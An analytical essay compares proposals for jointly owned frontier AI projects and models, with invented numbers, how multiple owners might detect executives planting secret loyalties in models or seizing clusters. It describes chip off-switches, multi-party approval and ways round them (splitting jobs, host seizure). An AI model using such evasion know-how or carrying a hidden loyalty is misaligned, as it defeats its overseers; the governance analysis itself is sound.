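The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), in which the philosopher William MacAskill adapts the rules of the satellite organisation Intelsat and drafts a treaty. He calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project unless it approved and oversaw the work. Other countries that refrained from such training would get cheap access to the project's models and a share of the equity.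 Those that did not would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Companies that bought shares would receive profits but could not vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including which company to hire, when to deploy a model and what limits to put on the written rules for its behaviour, would need two-thirds of the votes. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7% to pass a major decision. The other founders' 15% would be just enough if they all agreed.

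However, the companies' shares carry no votes, and the draft treaty leaves open whether they count towards the total. If they don't, and companies buy all the shares on sale, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes by itself. The same could happen before the project had sold those shares.

| Shares that carry votes | Total | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52% |
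| All except the 23 for sale | 77 | 67.5% |
| Only the nine founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% |

MacAskill's main proposal would prevent this by also requiring at least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The draft treaty omits this second condition, so an ally negotiating from the draft would want to restore it.

Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, which might be tempted to seize it once the project had built AGI. Forethought's plan has two technical safeguards against this. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and give a part to each founder, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed. The draft treaty leaves out both safeguards.

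The people building the AI would still work for a company. The project would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and own the resulting models. Under the draft treaty, the limits on a model's written rules should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. This would forbid secret loyalties, but an executive who planted one would hide it. The plan has no resident evaluators, no inspection of training data and no protection for employees who report their boss.

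Dividing the weights wouldn't solve this problem. With ordinary methods, the chips need the complete model to train or run it, so the contractor's engineers would have access to it during that work. Dividing the weights would mainly protect finished models in storage.

Replacing a contractor could also be hard. Choosing the company is a major decision, so replacing it presumably would be too, and the United States could block that with its 52%. If an American president were protecting the company's chief executive, the allies' main remedy would be the kill switches, which would stop all the work even if the chief executive were the only problem.

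MacAskill relies heavily on the partners' suspicion of one another, expecting each democracy to fear domination by the others and so demand checks and balances. He also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. This is a reasonable argument about presidents and prime ministers, but it doesn't apply to a chief executive chosen by a private company. MacAskill counts concentration of power among his main worries when he compares the project with well-regulated private development.

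MacAskill's terms favour the United States because he thinks it would reject a plan that didn't. It would give up some control in return for the allies' money and talent and a more secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. MacAskill admits that such threats seem unlikely now, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

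### Shares for the whole world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which private companies would continue to develop AI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. No foreign country could buy more than a set share, perhaps 20%. The host government would regulate the companies, which would keep their staff and managers. Bostrom regards the present situation as an imperfect version of this model. He says he isn't strongly convinced of it but wants people to be able to compare it with the alternatives.

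Bostrom's main argument is practical. A new international organisation could take years to negotiate, and nobody would know how well it worked until it was running. Company law and property rights already exist, and investors already rely on them. Private investors would also supply most of the money. AI companies would resist a plan that took away their business, and Bostrom doubts that contract work for an Intelsat-style project would appeal to them as much as running their own. If powerful AI is only a few years away, a plan that can start immediately has a large advantage, even over a better plan that would take too long to set up.

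He also argues that private ownership could be fairer than it sounds. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a project nationalised by the United States would exclude the other 96%. Poor people can't buy many shares, but governments, pension funds and charities could buy some on their behalf.

Bostrom suggests legal obstacles, public promises and data centres in several countries to stop the host government from seizing a company. He also hopes that rich and influential Americans who owned shares would oppose a seizure. A technical safeguard would give several countries a digital key each, which they would use to send regular signed messages to the data centres. The data centres would run only if they received enough messages. If nine countries held keys and four messages were needed, the data centres would keep running until six countries stopped sending messages.

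He suggests guarding against insiders by having the board meet more often than usual and giving it its own resources for internal oversight. Government representatives could also work inside the company, or an oversight board could monitor it continuously. In his view, this would leave the company and the government with substantial power, so each could check the other. This balance would help against a disloyal executive or an overreaching president, but it would fail if the two worked together.

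Giving outsiders shares might do little to restrain insiders, because insiders' shares could carry far more votes. Bostrom illustrates his model with three classes of shares, which carry one, ten and 1,000 votes each. In a company with 1,000 shares, someone with a single 1,000-vote share could outvote the owners of 999 one-vote shares. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread, but he also suggests using special share classes to let founders keep a large degree of control when their companies go public.

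SpaceX and Anthropic both did this when they listed their shares in 2026. A Norwegian pension fund could now own part of either company without being able to remove a director. So far, outside investors have gained the chance to invest that Bostrom wanted them to have, but far less of the shared control.

Bostrom recognises that individuals could have a lot of power under his model. If AI develops very quickly, regulators won't keep up, and he expects more to depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions. His remedy is to bring the government closer to the company, for example through regular meetings with senior officials. In one version, the government would also help a single company get far ahead by restricting its rivals and waiving competition law. Who ran that company would then matter even more.

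Critics doubt that investors could rely on the property rights the model needs. The Chinese government has great power over companies, and even an American promise not to nationalise might not be credible. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the United States to keep its financial commitments. Others object that the model doesn't cover deliberate misuse of AI, and he answers that governments could add rules to address it.

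Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the danger of a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it might be wrong to punish people financially for responding to existing incentives, though he accepts that governments could tax them more heavily. A tax would reduce the leaders' wealth, but they would keep their jobs and their access to the AI models.

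### A partnership led by Washington

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would give the United States more control than MacAskill would. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and private companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet. Countries that contributed more money to that programme received better access to the technology and could bid for more of the work.

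Belfield considers giving each state one vote, weighting votes by contribution, or requiring everyone to agree. He thinks any of these could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, which it would be unlikely to accept. He expects the American government to make the decisions after notifying and consulting the others. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later, and leave if they were unhappy.

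The threat to leave would be most useful early on, when the project still needed the allies' money and equipment. Belfield proposes putting the clusters in the United States, protected by American security agencies. An ally that left after helping to pay for a cluster could not practically take its share of the machines home. Iran had a similar problem with the French enrichment plant it helped to finance.

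Private companies would build and run the first cluster as partners and share the profits. Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is unlikely because compensation could cost trillions of dollars and the companies would fight it. If the partnership went well, it would later absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers might then sell their most advanced chips only to the partnership, so a company that stayed independent would struggle to train a competitive model.

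He ranks three kinds of project by how well they would prevent misuse, which he defines to include concentrating power and eroding democracy. The allied partnership comes first, private companies second and a project run by one government last. The ranking is based on his judgement, not on data. His main reason is that a project involving several countries would require more public debate and more sharing of evidence. He contrasts this with the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, which the US government hid from its own vice-president and most of Congress.

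Belfield's security measures include background checks, limits on foreign travel and windowless workplaces where staff can't bring their phones. They are meant to stop people such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed secrets from the atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. They would do little against a chief executive with a security clearance and a legitimate reason to be there, and they might make it harder for his staff to warn outsiders.

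To offset the costs of secrecy, Belfield recommends strong protections for whistleblowers, a culture of internal debate, and oversight by Congress and the courts. These would be much more useful against senior insiders than background checks. But he mentions them only briefly and doesn't say whom an employee could contact or what that person could inspect.

The project might also transfer finished models to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country. The licensees could retrain the models for particular uses, but would be monitored to prevent them from copying the models or making dangerous changes. Belfield compares this to sending reactor fuel from an enrichment plant to power stations. But every licensee would have its own managers with access to the weights, and inspectors would have to watch all of them.

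### Mid-sized countries without a superpower

Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid depending on the United States or China. In their November 2025 blueprint, mid-sized countries with strong AI research would pool their computers, staff and data. They estimate that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than those two. Good salaries and a project with a public purpose might persuade many of them to return home.

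The partnership would hire researchers directly and train its own models at a few central sites. Existing companies in the member countries would adapt these models and build products with them, and some might contribute data in return for better access. Under the blueprint, the founding members would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

The blueprint doesn't set a voting rule either. Member governments would supervise the project, but its appointed leaders would have "operational autonomy" so that they could move quickly. Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid the slow search for consensus that held back some earlier international ventures, which is a sensible aim for a project trying to catch up with American companies. But governments would be handing daily control to a small group of managers, and the blueprint has no specific safeguards against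 those managers misusing that control.

Spreading the computers across several countries would offer some protection against a host government. If one country seized the machines on its territory, the others would still have theirs. The central sites would be harder to replace, because most of the leading researchers would work there.

Abecassis and colleagues expected the largest computing clusters to cost about $21 billion each by 2028. They argued that a group of countries could afford this, and that clever research could make up for a smaller budget. Anthropic alone has committed more than forty times that sum, mostly to computing. Those commitments cover many purchases rather than one cluster, but their size suggests that the budget gap may be wider than Abecassis and colleagues hoped. A partnership that fell far behind might have to rent computers from the companies it was trying to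 avoid.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union has already passed a law for shared public and private ownership of AI gigafactories, large data centres that would each have more than 100,000 advanced chips. The regulation was due to take effect the day after its publication on 19 January 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council paves way for creation of AI gigafactories*.

The Union can pay up to 17% of the cost of building the computing infrastructure, according to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026), and the participating states must at least match its contribution. Private partners pay the rest, along with all the running costs. If a gigafactory's computers cost €5 billion and the public side paid the minimum needed to get the full Union grant, the bill would look like this:

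| Who pays | Share of capital cost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 17% | €0.85 billion |
| Participating states | 17% | €0.85 billion |
| Private partners | 66% | €3.3 billion |

In this example, private partners would pay for about two-thirds of the gigafactory, compared with the third of Urenco that private utilities own.

The European Union's €4.12 billion could support about €24 billion of computing infrastructure if all of it went to gigafactories at the 17% rate. The regulation allows more money to be drawn from existing programmes later. Under the Union's legal text, other members should at least match any such contribution to a gigafactory.

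In return for its money, the Union owns a proportional share of the computers for at least five years. Financial contributions also determine how much computing time each party gets. Public bodies, companies doing EU-funded research, and smaller businesses get priority as users. According to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), the Union can pass its share of computing time on to European start-ups.

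Private companies face limits on how they use the rest. The company or organisation that coordinates a gigafactory must have its headquarters in the EU and remain under European control. It signs a hosting agreement with the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the public-private body that runs the EU's supercomputing programme. The agreement sets conditions on who owns the computers, how they operate and who can use them. Suppliers of chips and software can't lead the consortium. If they join it, the agreement must include safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence.

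These rules mainly protect Europe from dependence on foreign suppliers. A European manager could meet the requirement for European control and still misuse the cluster. The conflict-of-interest rules might catch a manager who secretly favoured a supplier, but they aren't designed to find a hidden loyalty in a model. To find one, the owners would need to inspect the model's training as well as share out the computing time.

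The gigafactories may also end up serving the companies that already build frontier AI. Open Future points out that Europe has too few large AI developers to fill them, so operators might have to lease capacity to bigger foreign companies. The Union would then own part of a cluster on which a foreign company's staff trained that company's model. As of February 2026, the Commission had gathered expressions of interest but had not yet issued a formal call for proposals.

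### Which plans have rules for insiders?

The plans differ most in what they would do about the project's own leaders.

| Plan | Who decides | Who employs the builders | Protection against the host state | Protection against the project's leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's international project | The US on most matters; a two-thirds vote on major ones | Contracted AI companies | Kill switches and divided weights, both missing from the draft treaty | A rule against AI loyal to one person |
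| Bostrom's open investment | Each company's board and voting shareholders | The AI companies | Shared keys, data centres abroad and legal obstacles | A stronger board, perhaps with government monitors |
| Belfield's allied partnership | The US government, after consulting allies | Private partners | Allies can object or leave | Background checks, whistleblower protection and outside oversight |
| Abecassis and colleagues' partnership | Appointed leaders, under member governments | The partnership | Computers in several countries | General government oversight |
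| EU gigafactories | A European-controlled coordinator, under a hosting agreement | Private operators and the cluster's users | The Union's part-ownership | Conflict-of-interest rules for suppliers |

The proposals by Forethought, Bostrom and Belfield each include something that could restrain a company's leaders. Forethought's rule addresses secret loyalties most directly but has no means of enforcement. Bostrom and Belfield offer better ways to detect misconduct, through employees or government monitors, but leave the details for later.

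Abecassis and colleagues come closest to assuming that public ownership is enough. They expect AI to be developed responsibly if democratic governments share power, but don't explain how those governments would catch a director who deceived them. The EU's rules have a narrower purpose and can't fairly be faulted for failing to prevent a coup, but they would need substantial additions before a gigafactory could serve as a model for controlling frontier AI.

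MacAskill and Bostrom propose shared keys and divided weights to stop the American government from taking over, but these measures might also help restrain company insiders. If the project also required several countries' consent before anyone retrained a model or ran it without safeguards, an executive would need that consent too. The countries would then need staff who understood such requests well enough to refuse them.

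## Would several owners restrain insiders and governments better than one?

Three owners can catch a disloyal executive more often than one if each keeps monitoring the project and can act without the others' permission. If they rely on one another to monitor it and must all agree before anyone acts, they can do worse than a sole owner. Shared ownership also reduces each government's influence over the project, but the government of the country where the cluster is located could still defeat most of the safeguards available in 2026.

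### Why more owners can mean less watching

In economics, a principal is someone who hires an agent to act for him. The agent usually knows more about the work and may exploit this, so the principal has to spend time and money checking on him. A jointly owned company has several principals, its owners, and one set of managers who act as their agents.

*Monitoring a Common Agent* (Khalil, Martimort and Parigi, 2005) models two investors who fund one project. Only the manager learns how much profit it makes, and he may hide some of it. If the investors check with efforts p1 and p2, each between 0 and 1, together they recover a fraction p1 + p2 − p1p2 of the profit. Subtracting p1p2 avoids double-counting money that both would have found.

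Suppose the profit is £100 and two investors each put in effort of 0.3. They recover £51 and split it equally. If one raises its effort to 0.31, they recover another 70p rather than £1, because the partner would have found the other 30p anyway. That investor keeps half of the 70p, or 35p, while a sole investor would have kept the full £1 from the same extra effort.

Khalil and colleagues found that investors who decide separately how much to check may check less in total than a single investor would. If they can coordinate their checking or verify each other's, they check more than a single investor would. This is a good reason for co-owners to share an auditor, or at least to show one another what they have inspected.

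Each owner has a stronger reason to watch for a power grab than for hidden profit, because a government that lost its independence to an AI company's chief executive would lose all of it, however few shares it held. But owners may still monitor too little, because expert inspectors cost money every year, the danger may look remote, and a partner's inspectors might catch the plot anyway.

Local governments that share a service are also tempted to leave the work to each other. *Styles of Inter-municipal Cooperation and the Multiple Principal Problem* (Bel, Bischoff and colleagues) compares such arrangements in seven European countries. Its oldest example is the Dutch water boards, which date from the thirteenth century. Places far from the flood defences left the work to others, and floods were frequent. *Dealing with multiple principals in at arm's length organizations* (Voorn and van Genugten)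 reports both free-riding and duplicated supervision among six corporations that Dutch municipalities own jointly.

If managers are the main problem in a public company, one with many owners should waste more money, because nobody supervises it properly. But joint ownership should help if the main problem is politicians bending the company to win votes, because each of them has less influence. Norwegian refuse companies offer a test of these predictions. In *Does Public Ownership Impair Efficiency in Norwegian Refuse Collection?*, Sørensen (2008) found that companies with several municipal owners were less cost-efficient, often by enough to cancel the savings from their larger size. Joint ownership of an AI project would be meant to dilute political influence, but it might also weaken supervision of managers.

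The evidence from other countries is mixed, and it concerns inefficiency, which is very different from plotting a coup. Dutch studies disagree about whether cooperation saves money. In the German state of Hesse, jointly run wastewater associations were less efficient than municipalities that did the work themselves, while small towns that handed the job to a larger neighbour did better. Wastewater services are also much easier to monitor than frontier AI, and Bel and colleagues cite research suggesting that Polish municipalities cooperate more on services that are easy to monitor.

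### Managers with several masters

Managers could also exploit differences between the owners' goals. A chief executive could tell one government that its partner's inspectors were stealing trade secrets, and tell the partner that the first government wanted to slow the project to protect its own companies. Each would then share less with the other. Voorn, van Genugten and van Thiel (2019) reviewed research on jointly run public services and found that individual owners may lobby the managers, and that managers can gain more freedom.

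The owners could appoint one owner to monitor the organisation for all of them. This avoids duplication, but the monitor learns more than its partners and can withhold what it learns, much as France could at Eurodif. Bel and colleagues prefer an elected board between the owners and the organisation. In the Spanish regions of Aragon and Catalonia, another tier of local government often fills this role. Such a board could hire an AI project's auditors and receive their reports, but it would also give a plotter another small group to win over.

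Governments have also struggled to control international organisations. *Regaining control of errant agents?* compares the European Commission in 2015, during the eurozone crisis, with the World Health Organization in the 1990s. Member states found it easier to regain control when the organisation was less fragmented, when they monitored it centrally, and when they could credibly threaten it, for example with budget cuts. A budget cut might correct an organisation that drifts for years, but it would come too late to stop an executive who needs a computing cluster for only one weekend.

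*When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022) examined sixteen United Nations institutions and found two combinations of conditions under which they departed from their members' wishes. Both included staffing rules that favoured the organisation. In one, the institutions also had wide access to outside parties, and in the other they had broad authority and a vague mandate. An AI project might meet all these conditions if it chose its own staff, dealt directly with rich investors and had the aim in Forethought's plan, to develop AI "for the benefit of all humanity".

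Tighter rules might not be enough to restrain insiders. *Principal control and the risk of agency slack in international organizations* (Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein, 2024) studied eight large organisations and challenged the assumption that more control by members means less misbehaviour. Control limits what officials can do, but it doesn't explain how hard they will try to get around it. Owners of an AI project would therefore need to choose appointees as carefully as they write the rules.

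### An example with three owners

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the owners notice and decide independently. It shows how voting rules affect the result but does not estimate real odds.

Suppose an executive misuses a cluster, and each owner has a 30% chance of noticing. An owner that notices acts 80% of the time, because it sometimes thinks the evidence is too weak. A sole owner would then stop 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of misuse.

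Now suppose three such owners share what they find. All three miss the misuse with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so at least one notices in about 66% of cases. When at least one does, all three are willing to act 51% of the time, at least two 90% of the time, and at least one 99% of the time. Multiplying each of these figures by 66% gives the first column of results.

| Who must agree to a stop | Each owner detects 30% | Each relies on the others and detects 10% | Each detects 30%, but one owner protects the plotter |
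|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 34% | 14% | 0% |
| Any two | 59% | 24% | 33% |
| Any one | 65% | 27% | 49% |

If the owners rely on one another and must agree unanimously to act, they stop 14% of misuse, compared with 24% for the sole owner. Letting two of them act raises their rate to about the sole owner's.

Sharing findings matters a great deal. If the three owners kept their evidence private and each had to be convinced separately, they would stop only about 1% (0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24).

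The most doubtful assumption is that the owners are independent of one another. If they all relied on the same report from the host's regulator, they would notice or miss misuse together. They would then stop 30% of misuse if any one of them could act, and 15% if all had to agree.

Owners also make mistakes. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly trying to halt an innocent project, a sole owner would halt 5% of such projects. If any one of three owners can halt the work, the figure rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 14%. If two of the three must agree, it falls to 0.7%.

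### Many consents to start, few to stop

Letting any one owner halt the work, instead of requiring two, catches about 6 more plots in every hundred but adds about 13.5 false stops for every hundred innocent runs. If misuse occurs in one run in a hundred, then over 10,000 runs the one-owner rule would stop about 6 more plots and 1,340 more innocent runs. It is worth having only if a successful plot does more than about 210 times as much harm as a false stop.

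A coup would easily pass that test if a false stop only paused work for a few days, but it might not if every false stop destroyed months of work. So the argument for letting one owner halt a project depends on keeping the halt short and easy to reverse.

Permission to start something dangerous is different, because requiring more approvals lets fewer dangerous requests through. Suppose an executive asks to run a model without safeguards, and each of three owners independently has a 0.3 probability of wrongly approving such a request. If one approval is enough, 66% of dangerous requests get through. If two are needed, 22% do, and if all three are needed, 3% do. Wrongly refusing a harmless request causes a delay, and the engineers can ask again, but a wrong approval may be impossible to reverse if somebody copies the model.

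Owners should therefore require more consents for steps that are harder to undo. This usually means requiring many consents to start something and few to stop it. By this standard, the Treaty of Almelo's unanimity rule suits exports of centrifuges but not emergency orders to the company.

An owner might abuse its power to halt the project. For example, a government could call repeated halts to help its own national AI company, and if its right to do so were unlimited, it could end the project alone. The owners could agree that a halt lapses after three days unless a second owner confirms it, and that each owner may call only four a year. One owner acting alone could then stop the project for at most 12 days a year, or about 3% of the time.

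An owner that can order a three-day halt could still choose the worst three days, for example during a cyberattack. Halts should therefore apply first to training and internal research, and only in an extreme case to services that hospitals or armed forces are using. Three days is also little time to persuade a sceptical partner, so a halt should automatically preserve the logs and open the site to every owner's inspectors.

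A time limit can't protect the power to start, because an owner can refuse every request. Having more owners can help. With nine owners and six consents needed, 2.5% of dangerous requests would get through on the same assumptions, about as few as when three owners must all agree, but blocking a harmless request would take four owners instead of one. This again depends on the owners deciding independently, and several small allies might follow the largest.

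### What owners would need to see and do

An owner would need more than shares to have a 30% chance of noticing a problem. It would need standing access to records of what the chips were doing, who had used a model without safeguards and who had changed the monitoring. These records should come directly from the cluster's systems rather than through a summary from the chief executive, and should reach all the owners at once so that none can bargain with information the others lack.

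Forethought warns that having more participants in an international project could make secrets harder to keep. To limit this risk, inspectors could read the most sensitive records on site without taking copies. A pension fund that owned shares wouldn't need to see them at all.

Mixing staff from different owners would help most in the teams that a plotter has to get past, such as security, training data and release. An executive who wanted to plant data in the training set would have to deceive someone whose career depended on another government. But if the project alone decides promotions, these employees answer to the executive, and if their home governments decide promotions, they may behave like spies or lobbyists. The owners could let the project direct these employees' daily work but require the appointing owner's consent to dismiss them.

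The owners could share one good audit team or keep several separate ones. Suppose three owners jointly fund an auditor who detects half of all misuse and reports to each of them. If any owner can halt the work, they stop about 50% of misuse, compared with 27% for three owners who rely on one another and 65% for three diligent ones. But a plotter then has only one team to deceive. If each owner also keeps a small team that detects just 10% of misuse, the combined figure rises to 63%.

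Multi-party authorisation would put the rule about starting a training run into practice. An engineer submits the code, a list of the training data and a statement of purpose. The system computes a digital fingerprint of this package, and each owner's reviewer examines the contents and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The cluster runs the job only if it has enough signatures and the fingerprint still matches the package. The same procedure could cover retraining a finished model, copying its weights elsewhere, using it without safeguards or switching off the logs.

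Reviewers could still miss a loyalty hidden in data they had approved, as auditors often did in experiments. They also couldn't approve every task in a company with tens of thousands of AI agents, so small jobs would have to be approved automatically. An executive could exploit this by splitting a large job into small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a model in which the training of one well-known AI system could in theory pass as 58 smaller runs. The limit for automatic approval should therefore apply to the total computing power that a person or team has used.

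### Which of these tools exist in 2026?

Owners could introduce a software version of this procedure fairly soon, since cloud companies already control who may use their machines. But the people who administer the software can change it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes building the requirement into the chips, so that they start a frontier training run only after all the parties have cryptographically approved it.

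Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated the readiness of 20 hardware-related measures in April 2026. He put multi-party approval in the lowest category, "speculative", because nobody had built a prototype. Designers would still have to decide who manages the keys and what happens when a signatory doesn't reply. An owner could block the project by ignoring its messages if silence counts as refusal, but if it counts as consent, an executive could get a request approved by submitting it on a public holiday, when signatories may not reply.

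Off-switches inside the chips are closer to reality. In one design, a chip has an allowance that falls as it computes, and it needs a signed licence to top this up. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or, in another design, drops to 1% of its normal speed. Licences work better than a shutdown command sent from abroad, because a host that cuts the cable to block the command also cuts off the licences its chips need.

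No chip on sale enforces such a rule for a group of governments. Ansari cites an estimate that this kind of hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If the work had begun when he published, the chips would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that engineers can't add such features to existing chips unless the right firmware is already there, so installed machines without it would remain outside the rule for as long as they lasted.

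The ratings below are Ansari's. The last column considers what would happen if the host government took over the site.

| Measure | Readiness in 2026 | If the host controls the building |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections on site | Usable now | The host can expel the inspectors, but its partners would know |
| Measuring electricity use | Usable now as a rough guide | The host can cut off the meter readings, but satellites may still detect heat |
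| Access controls run by a cloud company | Usable now | The host can replace the administrators |
| Chips that prove what they have run | Needs research | The host has the chips and time to attack them |
| Off-switches in chips | Needs research | The chips stop when their licences run out, unless the host defeats the switch |
| Multi-party approval in chips | Speculative | There is no working design to judge |

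Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, have more confidence in simple methods. They compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, four included kill switches and four required an authority's approval before training. If monitoring leaves any doubt, they write, someone can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. This assumes that inspectors have continuing physical access, and they deliberately left legal and sovereignty problems aside. Those are the main problems for joint owners, because anyone cutting the power would have to do it on the host's territory.

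### If the host seizes the cluster

With the tools available in 2026, the partners would lose control of the site the same day if the host's police escorted the foreign inspectors out and told the engineers to keep working.

Future chips might make this harder. Ansari distinguishes attackers by their resources. A company would mostly look for flaws in the software, and a well-funded group might physically tamper with some chips. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits, but altering thousands of chips this way would be impractical. He worries more that a state could plant a weakness during design or manufacture, which would then be in every chip. The partners in an American-hosted project would have particular reason to check for this, since American companies design most of the leading chips.

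Ansari recommends making sure that tampering with the hardware leaves evidence, since he doesn't expect the hardware to be unbreakable. Nuclear inspectors also rely on evidence of tampering. This would deter a host that wanted to cheat secretly and stay in the partnership, but it would do much less to deter one that had decided to break openly with its partners.

Stopping the chips also wouldn't erase a model the host had already copied and could run at a smaller site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips, but might miss smaller ones.

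The best protection available now is to spread the project out, as Urenco's partners did with their plants. Each major partner would need a working cluster, a copy of the model and staff who could run it. Forethought suggests that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, and a host would have less of an opportunity if it expected its partners to keep an equally good model. This protects the owners from one another, but it also gives them more insiders to watch, because every extra site needs managers with access to the weights. If each site has a 1% chance per year of a manager trying to misuse the model, three sites together have about a 3% chance.

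### If an insider finds an ally among the owners

An executive may not need to deceive all the owners if one of them will protect him. In the three-owner example, a single protector can always block action by voting no if all three must agree to stop him. The honest owners still stop 33% of misuse if two owners are enough to act, and 49% if any one is enough. If two owners protect him, the third can stop misuse only if it has the right to halt the work alone. It then stops 24%, the same as a sole owner.

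The real figures would probably be worse, because the ally could warn the executive about inspections and tell him what the others had found. Each owner should therefore be able to send inspectors without telling its partners first, and employees should be able to report to any owner's inspectors, not only the host's.

If the ally is the host government, the other owners may issue a valid order to halt and find that nobody on site will obey it. They could still withhold money, spare parts and new chips, check their own copy of the model for hidden loyalties, and warn the public. Companies outside the project could help too, if any still had comparable technology.

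### One project or several rivals?

Several plans for joint ownership would leave no such companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western countries' AI projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is.

Rival companies have the expertise to spot misconduct in one another's models and a commercial reason to expose it. Without rivals, an insider could probably install a secret loyalty in a model more easily. He could also keep the best systems to himself, because no competitor would be pushing the project to sell them. And a single project would be closer to the government, which would make collusion easier. There is only one President, as Forethought points out, and he can pay far more attention to one AI project than to five.

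The founders of a merged project could limit its powers and require it to share its technology. Forethought replies that these would be policies, which the project could abandon more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. As of March 2025, Forethought had not seen a plan with strong enough safeguards. Its later note *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

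There are serious arguments for a single merged project. Without close rivals, it could spend longer on testing, and MacAskill thinks that even a pause of a few months at the right moment could be hugely valuable. It might also be easier to defend against thieves, although it would attract more determined ones. These benefits mainly protect against accidents and theft, not against the project's own leaders. If several governments joined and the smaller partners had real powers, the project would be less closely tied to any one president, but this wouldn't replace rival engineers as a check on insiders.

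In the three-owner example, which is only a rough guide, a company with a sole owner fails to stop 76% of plots, while a joint project that any owner can halt fails to stop 35%. If the number of plots is the same either way, merging is worse when a successful plot in the joint project would do more than 2.2 times the harm of one in a separate company. Three separate companies might produce three times as many plotters, which would raise that threshold to about 6.5. Someone who secretly controlled the only frontier AI in the West could plausibly do enough harm to exceed either threshold, because nobody else in the West would have a comparable system to use against him.

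Companies could share ownership without merging. Forethought describes a central project that would carry out only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. The project would then give several private companies access to models close to its best, which they could adapt and sell. Forethought also suggests keeping separate projects but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trained a much more capable model.

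A group of governments could also hold the same inspection and halting rights in several competing companies. Each company's engineers could then test the others' models, and an executive who took control of one company would still face its rivals. However, the owners would need enough expert inspectors for every company, and the companies would still be racing one another.
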